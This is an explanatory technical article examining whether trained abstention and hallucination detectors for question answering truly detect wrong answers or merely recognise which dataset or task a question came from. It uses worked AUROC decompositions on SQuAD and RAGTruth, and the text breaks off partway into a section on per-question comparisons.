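# Whether learned abstention models detect answer errors or only recognize the source domain

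## What an abstention model predicts, and two ways it can succeed

A selective question answering system may decline to answer, whereas an ordinary one returns its best guess to every question, however weak the guess. The selective system gives each guess a confidence score and shows the guess to the user only if the score is high enough. The score can come from a second model, which developers train on a record of the first model's right and wrong answers.

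When such a second model does well on a test set that mixes questions from several sources, the result is ambiguous. It may distinguish right answers from wrong ones, or it may only recognize question types on which the first model does poorly. If the first model is poor at trivia, for example, the second may lower its score for every trivia question by the same amount, including those the first model answered correctly.

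### The setting and its measures

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studies abstention for systems that also receive questions from unfamiliar sources. The base model, which is the question answering model whose answers are judged, reads a passage and a question. It assigns probabilities to the possible stretches of text in the passage and proposes the most probable one as its answer. The system shows the answer if a confidence score for that answer is at or above a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

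*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines two quantities that describe what a given threshold achieves. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the error rate on those answers. A system that answers six of ten questions and gets one of the six wrong has a coverage of 60% and a risk of about 17%. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too.

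The right threshold depends on the application, so researchers prefer measures that don't rely on a single arbitrary threshold. One is coverage at a fixed accuracy, which is the largest share of questions the system can answer while keeping, say, 80% of its answers correct. Another is the risk-coverage area, which *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes as the error rate on the answered cases averaged over all thresholds. Lower is better, but a more accurate base model lowers the area even if the confidence score is no better at ranking answers. Some papers abbreviate the risk-coverage area to AUC, which invites confusion with the measure described next.

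AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used it to assess the simplest confidence score, the probability that the base model gives its own top answer, which the question answering literature calls MaxProb. All of these measures depend only on the order of the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, but adding a constant only to the scores from one source can change them a great deal.

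### Training a correctness predictor

Unlike MaxProb, a correctness predictor needs training. Papers also call it a calibrator, a probe or an abstention model. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) define a correctness predictor as any system that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, given the question and the response. They train theirs on a "correctness dataset", in which each entry contains a prompt, the base model's response and a label marking the response right or wrong.

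To build an abstention model, developers run the base model on questions with known answers and mark each of its answers right or wrong. They then compute features, which are the numbers used as input, and fit a classifier that predicts the right-or-wrong label from those features.

Marking can be as simple as checking for an exact match with the reference answer, as Kamath and colleagues did. Free-form answers from language models need more judgement, and developers now often use another language model to mark them. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) labels answers by the unanimous vote of one judge model under three differently worded prompts. A blind human check of 100 items agreed with 98% of the labels.

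The features vary much more. The calibrator of Kamath and colleagues is a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, and its inputs are seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the proposed answer and the base model's five highest probabilities. Xiao and colleagues fine-tune a whole language model on the text of the question and response, using about 10,000 labelled examples per base model. A third approach uses the base model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) record the activation vector at the last word of the question, before the model has produced any output. They average the vectors for questions the model went on to answer correctly and subtract the average for questions it got wrong. The difference is a direction, and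 a new question's score is how far its vector lies along it.

Developers also have to choose which questions go into the training set, and this choice creates the ambiguity. A question's domain here means its source, usually the dataset it came from. Kamath and colleagues trained their calibrator half on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that the base model had also trained on, and half on one other dataset, which they call known out-of-domain data. They tested it on SQuAD mixed with another, unknown domain. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals* takes its training questions from three datasets that require several steps of reasoning and holds out three single-step datasets for testing. Mixing domains is sensible because real users ask questions from more than one. But the base model's base rate of correctness, the share of questions it answers correctly, usually differs between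 domains. A classifier that learns to predict whether an answer is right will use that difference if the features reveal the domain.

### Two explanations for a good score

Under the first explanation, the predictor detects errors, so within any one domain it tends to score correct answers higher than wrong ones.

Under the second explanation, the score depends on the domain, and any differences between questions in the same domain are unrelated to correctness. In the pure case, called a domain-only score, all questions in a domain receive the same score.

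A score that only identifies the domain can still have a high AUROC. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each, and the same arithmetic applies to two domains of ten questions each. The base model gets nine answers right in the first domain, where every answer has a score of one, and one right in the second, where every answer has a score of zero. With ten correct and ten wrong answers, there are 100 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. In 81 pairs, the correct answer comes from the first domain and the wrong one from the second, so the score ranks them correctly. In one pair, the domains are reversed and the score ranks them incorrectly. The remaining 18 pairs are ties within a single domain, and each counts as half a correct ranking. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even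 though the score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones within either domain.

The same count yields three measures. Pooled AUROC uses all 100 pairs and is 0.90. Within-domain AUROC uses only the 18 pairs from the same domain and is 0.50, which is chance level. Between-domain AUROC uses the other 82 pairs and is 0.99. A paper that reports only the pooled figure doesn't show how much of it came from each kind of pair.

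The second explanation has two forms. In one, the predictor recognizes domains from its training and has in effect memorized the base model's accuracy on each. In the other, the predictor's score falls as an input looks less like the base model's training data, whether or not the answer is correct. The two can produce nearly identical scores on the predictor's training domains, because the base model is usually less accurate on the domains that are less familiar to it.

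A predictor that detects errors and one that recognizes domains can behave differently on a new domain. Suppose a base model was trained on encyclopedia articles, and its correctness predictor was trained on encyclopedia and news questions. The operator now adds patient information leaflets, which are written in plain language and on which the base model happens to do well. A predictor that memorized domains has learned nothing about leaflets. Its scores could be high or low, depending on whether leaflets resemble encyclopedia articles or news reports in whatever feature it relied on. A predictor that reacts to unfamiliarity will lower its scores for all the leaflet questions, and the system will withhold many correct answers. If the base model had done badly on leaflets, the same low scores would have looked like error detection. Success on an unseen domain is therefore weaker evidence of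 error detection than it seems.

An unfamiliarity score can vary within a domain, since some leaflets are more unusual than others. If the unusual leaflets are also harder, the score will partly separate right answers from wrong ones within that domain. The distinction between the two explanations is therefore less sharp than it is for a predictor that has memorized domains.

### The log-odds identity

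A short piece of probability theory separates the two contributions. Write z for the features of a question and its answer, and d for the domain. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Bayes' rule states that the odds of a correct answer after seeing z equal the odds before seeing z, multiplied by how much more likely z is among correct answers than among wrong ones. Applied inside domain d, and with logarithms taken, it gives:

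logit P(correct | z, d) = logit P(correct | d) + log [ P(z | correct, d) / P(z | wrong, d) ]

The first term on the right, the logit of the domain's base rate, represents domain knowledge. The second, the log likelihood ratio of the features within the domain, represents error detection. The first term is the same for every question in a domain, so it cannot change the order of those questions and contributes to AUROC only through pairs from different domains. The second term can help rank pairs both within and across domains.

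A hypothetical example shows how domain base rates and features of individual answers combine. If 80% of answers are correct in one domain and 40% in another, a feature twice as common among correct answers as among wrong ones in both domains raises the probability of correctness to 89% in the first and 57% in the second. A feature half as common among correct answers as among wrong ones lowers the probabilities to 67% and 25%. An ideal predictor therefore correctly ranks an answer with the unfavorable feature from the stronger domain (67%) above an answer with the favorable feature from the weaker domain (57%).

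In the SQuAD experiment, Kamath and colleagues found that a MaxProb of 0.6 meant about an 80% chance of a correct answer if the question came from SQuAD and 45% if it came from elsewhere. The base model's overall accuracy was 81% on SQuAD and averaged about 39% over the five other datasets. With these numbers, the likelihood term in the identity is close to zero for SQuAD (about −0.06) and slightly positive for the rest (about 0.25). A MaxProb of 0.6 is therefore nearly neutral evidence on SQuAD and weak evidence of a correct answer elsewhere, so the whole gap between 80% and 45% comes from the base rates. The figures are approximate, and the non-SQuAD ones pool five rather different datasets, but the base-rate gap is large enough that the conclusion still holds.

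A correctness predictor normally receives z and not d, but this does little to prevent it from relying on the domain when d can be inferred from z. Passage length, one of the seven features above, differs greatly between the datasets, as Kamath and colleagues point out.

Knowing the domain can also help with error detection itself, because the likelihood term may differ between domains. Kamath and colleagues tried question length as a feature and found no benefit. They suspected that a long question in SQuAD is easier because it offers more words to match against the passage, while a long question in HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, may join two conditions that the base model cannot combine. If so, a longer question makes a correct answer more likely in SQuAD and less likely in HotpotQA, and only a predictor that recognizes the domain can use question length correctly.

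A predictor can both use the domain and detect errors, so the useful question is how much of its performance comes from each.

### Why the domain is a confounder

A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them move together without either affecting the other. Here the confounder is the domain, which affects both how an input looks (passage length, vocabulary, question style) and how often the base model is right. In data pooled across domains, an input's appearance will therefore predict correctness even if the two are unrelated within every single domain.

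Medical imaging supplies the clearest measured case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Using the hospital alone to predict pneumonia gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled images. A network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, so a network trained to detect pneumonia could use this shortcut. The network trained for that task on both sources reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the National Institutes of Health images alone. It had learned to detect pneumonia to some degree, but much less well than its pooled score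 suggests.

Zech and colleagues then drew samples that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, the network did better on new images from the same hospitals than when the rates were equal, but the gain did not carry over to a third hospital system. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because only the base rates varied.

The domain's influence on a score can also make the score worse at detecting errors. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tested untrained statistics of a language model's internal state on answers made wrong by adding a number to the right one. For the largest errors, one statistic based on the model's attention reached an AUROC of 0.86 on multiplication, 0.75 on historical dates and 0.65 on counting words, but only 0.60 when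 the three domains were pooled. The score varied more between domains than between right and wrong answers, and nothing had aligned its variation with the domains' base rates. Part of the drop may have another cause, since the pooled test used a single layer, while the statistic worked best at a late layer for multiplication and at a middle layer for the other two domains. Unlike these statistics, a predictor can be trained, and training can align the domain's effect on the score with the domain's base rate.

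Domain knowledge is still useful to a user. If the base model gets 80% of answers right in one domain and 40% in another, the predictor should withhold more answers from the second. A predictor that ignored the difference would show more wrong answers at the same coverage. But domain knowledge misleads once those rates change, for instance after an update to the base model. It also doesn't help an operator whose questions all come from one domain, because a domain-only predictor gives every answer the same score, and the threshold can only show all of them or none.

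### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Outlier detection means recognizing inputs that differ from a model's training data, while error detection means recognizing wrong answers. Two invented questions show how much these tasks can differ, again for a base model trained on encyclopedia articles.

Suppose a base model receives an ordinary encyclopedia passage: "The town hall opened in 1874 and burned down in 1902. Its replacement opened in 1906." Asked when the present town hall opened, it answers 1874, which is wrong. It also receives a message from an online forum: "ugh ferrys dead til 6pm, engine trouble again lol". Asked when the ferry will run again, it answers 6pm, which is right. An ideal outlier detector passes the first answer and withholds the second, while an ideal error detector does the opposite.

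Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured the effect of such mismatches in image classification. They simulated a perfect outlier detector by giving it the true labels for familiar and unfamiliar images, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. The detector did best when the unfamiliar images showed objects outside the classifier's categories, because every answer on those images is wrong by definition. Even then, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, such as brightened or blurred copies, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. At one level of brightening, the classifier was still right on 80% of the images, compared with 94% of the originals.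 Question answering is more like the case of altered images, since a base model often answers correctly outside its own domain.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had already stated the two tasks as separate problems, but they proposed MaxProb as a baseline for both, and it worked reasonably well on both. MaxProb therefore carries some of each kind of information before any further training. Evaluation practice has been slow to separate the two. Jaeger and colleagues objected that outlier-detection researchers say they aim to catch a classifier's failures, but then test against an outlier label that is unrelated to whether the classifier failed. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) still found that the usual metrics treat the two dimensions largely independently, and called for joint evaluation.

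A joint test set alone can't show whether a score detects errors or only unfamiliar inputs. The base model errs more often on unfamiliar inputs, so a score that tracks unfamiliarity will also predict some errors. This benefit is limited, though, since an outlier detector that Kamath and colleagues trained on the same features as their calibrator did worse than plain MaxProb at deciding when to abstain.

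## First test: how well would a domain label alone do?

An assessor can run the first test without access to the correctness predictor. The assessor scores each question by the base model's accuracy on that question's domain, then computes the measures the paper reports. This requires only those accuracies and the number of questions from each domain. If the domain-only score does about as well as the predictor, the published result is not evidence that the predictor detects errors.

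Zech and colleagues added such a comparison to their X-ray study only after external review. For language models, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that a rule using only the type of task reached an AUROC of 0.71 on one benchmark, compared with 0.73 for a leading detector. They recommend checking every detector against naive rules of this kind.

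### A worked example with SQuAD

Kamath and colleagues published the accuracies needed for the calculation. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on SQuAD and tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets. BERT's answer exactly matched a reference answer on 80.95% of the SQuAD questions and an average of 38.9% of the others.

The accuracies in the table below are theirs, and the other figures are calculated from those accuracies. The domain-only score ranks every SQuAD question above every question from the other dataset and orders the questions within each dataset at random.

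| Dataset mixed with SQuAD | Accuracy | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Risk-coverage area | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.43% | 51.5% | 24.0 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 44.88% | 51.4% | 24.6 | 0.69 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 42.78% | 51.3% | 24.9 | 0.70 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 40.45% | 51.2% | 25.3 | 0.71 |
| SearchQA (*Jeopardy!* clues) | 17.98% | 50.8% | 28.7 | 0.81 |
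| Mean | 38.9% | 51.2% | 25.5 | 0.72 |

The system first answers all 4,000 SQuAD questions and gets 3,238 right, 38 more than 80% accuracy requires. It can then answer questions from the other dataset until its overall accuracy falls to 80%. Each of these answers adds 0.389 correct answers on average, which is 0.411 short of the 0.8 required, so the surplus of 38 lasts for about 92 questions. The system therefore answers 4,092 of the 8,000 questions, a coverage of 51%. At a target of 90%, coverage is zero because the system is not accurate enough even on SQuAD alone.

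The error rate is 19.05% at every coverage up to one half. Beyond that, the system adds questions with an error rate of 61.10%, so the overall error rate at coverage c is 61.10 − 21.02/c, where 21.02 is half the accuracy gap between the two datasets. The overall rate rises to 40.07% when the system answers everything. Averaging over all values of c gives a risk-coverage area of 40.07 − 21.02 × ln 2, or about 25.5. The ln 2 comes from integrating 1/c between one half and one.

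A random score has an area of 40.07, since its error rate is the same at every coverage, and the best possible score has an area of 9.64 according to Kamath and colleagues. The domain label therefore covers nearly half the distance from random to perfect. Their calibrator reached 18.47, and the label alone reproduces about two thirds of its improvement over a random score. A perfect dataset label could not produce the remaining third. Recognizing domains may still account for less than two thirds of the calibrator's improvement, because a predictor could reach the same area with weaker domain recognition and stronger error detection.

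AUROC has a simple formula when there are two domains and the score ranks one of them, the source, above the other:

AUROC = 1/2 + [P(source | correct) − P(source | wrong)] / 2

The first probability is the share of correct answers that come from the source domain, SQuAD, and the second is the same share among wrong answers. In the average mixture, these are 67.5% and 23.8%. If we draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, the correct one comes from SQuAD and the wrong one from the other dataset in 51.5% of cases. The reverse happens in 7.7% of cases, and the remaining 40.8% are ties, where both answers come from the same dataset. Adding half the ties to the 51.5% gives an AUROC of 0.72. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) explains that ties count half because AUROC is the area under a curve whose points are joined by straight lines.

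To check the formula, we can apply it to the pneumonia counts that Zech and colleagues report for the two hospital systems in their X-ray study. It gives 0.857, close to the 0.861 they measured.

The SearchQA row shows why more than one measure is useful. The domain label has its highest AUROC there because the accuracy gap is widest, but it also has its worst area because the base model gets most SearchQA questions wrong.

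### The problem with a single accuracy target

At 80% accuracy, the label covers 51% of questions, compared with the 48% that Kamath and colleagues report for MaxProb and the 56% they report for the calibrator. At 90% accuracy, however, the label covers no questions while MaxProb still covers 21%, so we can't conclude that a domain label is a better confidence score than MaxProb.

The 51% figure depends on SQuAD accuracy being just above the 80% target. If SQuAD accuracy were 79%, the label's coverage at that target would be zero, and if it were 85%, coverage would be 56%. The surplus of 38 correct answers over the target is only about one and a half times the standard error (about 25 answers for a sample of 4,000), so a different sample of SQuAD questions could have eliminated it. The label's AUROC is much more stable, and would fall only from 0.72 to 0.71 if SQuAD accuracy fell from 80.95%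 to 79%.

If a paper reports coverage at only one accuracy target, a domain-only score can therefore look excellent or useless, depending on how that target compares with the accuracy on the strongest domain. An assessor should compute the domain-only baseline over the whole accuracy-coverage curve and be especially wary of a target within a few points of any domain's accuracy.

### How the gap and the mixture change the baseline

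The AUROC formula can also be written in terms of quantities that the assessor can vary. If s is the source's share of the questions, a and b are the accuracies on the source and the other domain, and A is the overall accuracy, then:

AUROC = 1/2 + s(1 − s)(a − b) / [2A(1 − A)]

The table applies this to a base model with SQuAD's 80.95% accuracy and a score that always ranks SQuAD first.

| Accuracy on the other domain | SQuAD share 10% | SQuAD share 50% | SQuAD share 90% |
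|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 39% | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 80.95% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

If the model is equally accurate in both domains, the domain label doesn't help predict errors, however easy the domains are to tell apart. The baseline is also weaker when one domain dominates the test set, because fewer pairs span the two domains. A half-and-half test set therefore favors a predictor that recognizes domains, and an operator who expects one unfamiliar question in ten should recompute the baseline for that mixture.

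In the last row, the unfamiliar domain is the easier one. A score based on base rates would rank that domain first and reach an AUROC of 0.59 on an even mixture. An unfamiliarity score would still rank it last, giving an AUROC of 0.41. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) reports such a case. It trained a larger BERT model on six datasets and tested it on others the model had not seen. On one of these, RelationExtraction, the model scored 84.7 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Its average on the six training datasets was 76.3. RelationExtraction was probably so easy because it has template questions such as "Where was x educated at?" and passages averaging only 30 tokens (words or pieces of words).

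Current benchmarks can have much wider gaps than the SQuAD experiment. *HalluScan* (2026) reports error rates of 2.5% on a set of commonsense questions, 74% on Natural Questions and 93% on TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite false answers. For a model with the first and last of these error rates, a domain label would have an AUROC of 0.95 on an even mixture. (The 2.5% rests on only five errors in 200 answers, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

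With more than two domains, the assessor pairs every correct answer with every wrong one. A pair scores one point if the wrong answer comes from a domain with a lower base rate of correct answers, half a point if both come from the same domain, and zero otherwise. The AUROC is the total score divided by the number of pairs. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports the number of right and wrong answers a small Microsoft reasoning model gave on each of ten datasets, with accuracy ranging from 97% on school mathematics to 26% on law exams. Based on those counts, the dataset label alone has an AUROC of 0.76. A confidence score with a pooled AUROC of 0.76 on the same questions would rank answers no better than the dataset label does.

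Some papers now warn readers about this. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.820 for a model's top probability, but adds that this figure overstates the model's performance because the probability partly reflects which dataset a question came from.

### A trained detector is not a perfect label

The baseline so far assumes a score that identifies the domain without error, but a real predictor has to infer the domain from its features. Kamath and colleagues trained an outlier detector that shows how well this works. It differed from their calibrator only in its training label, which marked whether a question came from SQuAD rather than whether the answer was right. They used its estimated probability that a question came from SQuAD as a confidence score.

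The detector had a risk-coverage area of 24.23, slightly better than the 25.5 of a perfect domain label. At 80% accuracy, its coverage was 37.91%, well below the label's 51%. At 90% accuracy, its coverage was 14.26%, while the label's was zero.

The detector's advantage at 90% must come from how it orders questions within a dataset, since a perfect domain label would order those questions at random. Five of its seven features are the base model's highest probabilities. The base model is therefore probably confident on the questions the detector scores as most like SQuAD, and the answers it is confident in are more often right. This lets the detector partly separate right answers from wrong ones, even though it was trained without correctness labels.

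The shortfall at 80% probably comes from questions that the detector assigned to the wrong domain. Overall accuracy drops below 80% if questions from the other dataset make up more than about 2.3% of the answers shown, assuming those questions have average accuracy.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid, because Kamath and colleagues trained the detector on one unfamiliar dataset and tested it on another. For example, the average passage has 137 tokens in SQuAD, 599 in NewsQA and 153 in Natural Questions, according to Fisch and colleagues. A detector that learned from NewsQA that long passages are unfamiliar would mistake most Natural Questions passages for SQuAD passages. The published results are averaged over all pairings of datasets, so we can't tell from them whether this happened, but image models show the same pattern. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*,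 Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) selected the internal features that best separated a model's familiar images from one unfamiliar set. This improved detection of that set but worsened detection of two others. Even a linear classifier that they trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images.

A predictor that learns only domains can therefore do better than the perfect domain label. The outlier detector, trained only on domain labels, beat the perfect label on area, though only by about 1.3 points. An assessor who can rerun the experiment should compute two baselines, the label itself and a domain classifier with the same features and training questions as the correctness predictor. If the correctness predictor improves on the label by a point or two, the gain may only reflect the same by-product of domain recognition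 that helped the outlier detector.

### Choosing labels when the data has none

A benchmark built from named datasets comes with domain labels, but a log of user questions usually doesn't. The simplest substitute is each question's source, such as the website, the product or the kind of document it came from. Without a record of the source, an assessor can sort the questions by content. *Organize the Web* (2025) describes a method for classifying web pages that would also work for questions. The researchers drafted topic and format categories, had a large language model classify sample pages, and revised the definitions after reviewing the results. They ended up with 24 topics and 24 formats.

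Question format should be labeled separately from topic because it can affect accuracy on its own. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that a model can get half of all two-option questions right by guessing, while a guess at an open-ended question is almost always wrong. A predictor that recognizes two-option questions will therefore score well on a mix of both formats, even if every question is about the same subject.

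The assessor should choose the domain labels before looking at which answers were right. If groups were chosen because the base model failed on them, the baseline would already contain information about which answers were wrong.

A domain-label baseline looks weaker than it should when the labels are coarse. Fisch and colleagues grouped their 12 test datasets by type of passage. Their larger BERT model's average F1 was between 56 and 67 in every group, but its F1 on individual datasets ranged from 41 to 85. An assessor that used only the type of passage would therefore miss most of the variation that a predictor could use.

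A dataset's name can also be too coarse a label. Seo and colleagues found that in ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions, the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-3-8B was close to 0 or 1 in many subject areas. In MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) lists an accuracy of 34% in abstract algebra and 68% in anatomy for a later model of the same size. On an even mixture of those two subjects, a subject label has an AUROC of 0.67. The label "MMLU" alone has an AUROC of 0.50, so an assessor relying on it could mistake a predictor that recognizes algebra for one that detects errors.

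Computing the baseline at several levels of detail is therefore useful, for instance by dataset, then by subject, then by subject and format. But labels can be too fine to be useful. With one label per question, the "base rate" is just whether that answer was right, so the baseline is perfect by construction.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) measures how much this distorts the result for AI agents that attempt each task several times. Across 18 settings, the median AUROC of the difficulty-only score was 0.954 when the failure rate used to score an attempt included that attempt, and 0.855 when it didn't.

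For questions, the remedy is to estimate base rates on one set and compute the baseline on another. Even then, the estimates are unreliable for small domains. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the estimated base rate can easily be off by ten points in either direction, which is enough to rank two similar domains in the wrong order.

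## Second test: comparing answers within one domain

The second test compares a predictor's scores for correct and wrong answers from the same domain, where recognizing the domain cannot help. This test is needed because the domain-only baseline shows how high a pooled score could be without any error detection, but not how a particular predictor reached its score. To run the test, an assessor needs the predictor's scores for individual answers.

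### Splitting pooled AUROC into two parts

Suppose a test set contains C correct and W wrong answers, of which c_d and w_d come from domain d. There are C × W ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and in c_d × w_d of these pairs both answers come from domain d. Adding up over the domains gives λ, the share of pairs that lie within a single domain:

λ = Σ c_d w_d / (C × W)

Because AUROC is a share of pairs, its value over all pairs is a weighted average of its values in any two groups that make up the whole:

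pooled AUROC = λ × within-domain AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-domain AUROC

This holds exactly for any score, however the predictor works. The within-domain AUROC here is an average over domains, weighted by each domain's number of pairs.

A domain-only score gives every answer in a domain the same value, so all within-domain pairs are ties and the within-domain AUROC is exactly 0.5, whatever the base rates are. A score that varies a great deal within domains can also have an average within-domain AUROC of 0.5, either because the variation is unrelated to correctness or because the score is informative in one domain and misleading in another.

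The average SQuAD mixture from the first test provides a check on the identity. About 41% of its pairs come from the same dataset. Among the remaining 59%, the correct answer comes from SQuAD 87% of the time, so a score that always ranks SQuAD first has a between-domain AUROC of 0.87. The identity gives 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.59 × 0.87 = 0.72, which matches the figure calculated directly from the domain label.

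Consider two predictors that both have a pooled AUROC of 0.80 on this mixture. The first ignores the domain and ranks pairs equally well within and between datasets, at 0.80 each. The second ranks every SQuAD answer above every other answer, which gives it 0.87 between datasets, so it needs only 0.70 within them to reach the same pooled score. The pooled figure does not show this difference, which would matter to an operator whose questions all came from one dataset.

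λ also shrinks as a benchmark grows more varied. With K domains of equal size and equal accuracy, λ is 1/K, so a collection of twenty such datasets has only 5% of its pairs within a dataset. Raising the within-domain AUROC from 0.5 to 0.9 would add just 0.02 to the pooled figure if the ranking between datasets stayed the same. Adding datasets makes a benchmark look more demanding, but it makes the pooled AUROC less informative about error detection.

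### A hallucination detector taken apart

Dubanowska and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 language model responses in which human annotators marked hallucinations, meaning content that the supplied text does not support. The responses cover three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarizing news articles, and data-to-text, which here means describing a business from a record in JSON, a format that stores data as labelled fields.

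ReDeEP, the main detector examined, combines two measurements from inside the language model: how much attention the model gives the supplied text, and how strongly the layers thought to hold learned knowledge change its prediction. Its designers expected hallucinations to be more common when the model relies less on the text and more on learned knowledge. A higher ReDeEP score means a more suspect answer, which reverses the ranking but doesn't change the decomposition.

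ReDeEP reported results for all three tasks together. The table gives the AUROC that Dubanowska and colleagues found for each task, and the result of the task-type rule from the first test, which flags every data-to-text answer and no others.

| Base model | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summaries | ReDeEP, pooled | Task-type rule, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 | 0.712 |
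| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 | 0.71 to 0.73 |

(The paper gives two slightly different values for the last entry.) In every row, the pooled figure is higher than the figure for any single task. With LLaMA-2 7B, the rule also outperformed the 0.704 scored by SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

The task-type rule works because hallucination rates differ so much by task. For LLaMA-2 7B, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of data-to-text answers, 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. Rates also differ by task for more accurate models. GPT-4 hallucinated in 28% of data-to-text answers but in only 4% of answers to questions and 8% of summaries. The task-type rule reached 0.776 on GPT-4's responses.

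But the published 7B rates cannot be the rates in the test set, because they would give the rule an AUROC of only 0.67 on three tasks of equal size, rather than 0.712. The precision and recall figures in the same paper are consistent with a test set of 150 answers per task, with 123 hallucinations in data-to-text, 52 in question answering and 51 in summaries. These counts reproduce the rule's AUROC of 0.712 and can be used to decompose ReDeEP's score.

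With these counts, about 27% of the pairs lie within a task. ReDeEP's within-task AUROC, averaged over those pairs, is 0.55, so its between-task AUROC must be about 0.80. The task-type rule scores 0.50 within tasks and 0.79 between them. ReDeEP separates some good answers from bad ones within a task, but nearly all of its advantage over chance comes from ranking answers from one task above answers from another.

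A detector can exploit the difference between tasks only if its inputs reveal the task. To check whether they do, Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognize the JSON task from LLaMA-2 7B's last-layer activations at the final token. It reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the test set. A hallucination detector that reads activations could therefore identify the task perfectly, though this doesn't prove that any particular detector uses the JSON format.

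The activations also contain some information about errors within a task. With LLaMA-2 7B, linear probes, which classify using a weighted sum of the activations, reached 0.690 on question answering, 0.656 on data-to-text and 0.638 on summaries. All three figures are above ReDeEP's, but they are probably somewhat optimistic because the paper reports results from the layers that worked best. When the researchers used the layer that did best on the pooled data and trained and tested a probe on each task separately, the figures fell to 0.572, 0.556 and 0.601. With LLaMA-3 8B, the question-answering figure fell from 0.875 to 0.648.

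Detectors trained on RAGTruth performed near chance on LLaMA-2 7B's answers to SQuAD questions, which all have the same format. The AUROCs of five methods ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. A linear probe trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.686, so the activations did contain usable information about errors there. The loss of the task shortcut explains part of the failure, but not all of it, because a within-task signal that worked generally would also have worked on SQuAD. The two datasets also define errors differently. Annotators marked unsupported content in RAGTruth, while for SQuAD another language model compared each answer with a reference, so a detector of unsupported content might miss some answers labeled wrong in SQuAD.

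The shortcut can also make transfer look successful. ReDeEP has settings that researchers tune on labelled data. For LLaMA-3 8B, settings tuned on RAGTruth gave an AUROC of 0.50 on a second dataset, Dolly, while settings tuned on Dolly gave 0.72 on RAGTruth. The task-type rule does about as well on RAGTruth without any tuning, so the 0.72 may not show that the method generalizes from Dolly to RAGTruth.

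### From domains to single questions

Language models usually produce answers by random sampling, so the same model can answer the same question many times and be right only some of the time. An assessor can then treat each question as its own domain. A correct and a wrong answer to the same question share their topic, format and difficulty, so a score can only rank them based on something specific to the individual answer.

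In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) used this comparison to examine claims that a language model's activations early in an answer reveal whether the answer will be correct. The data came from a public collection in which a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model had answered 128 mathematics problems 256 times each. Bulut fed the recorded answers back through the model, collected the activations after the first four tokens, and trained a probe on some problems to predict success on others.

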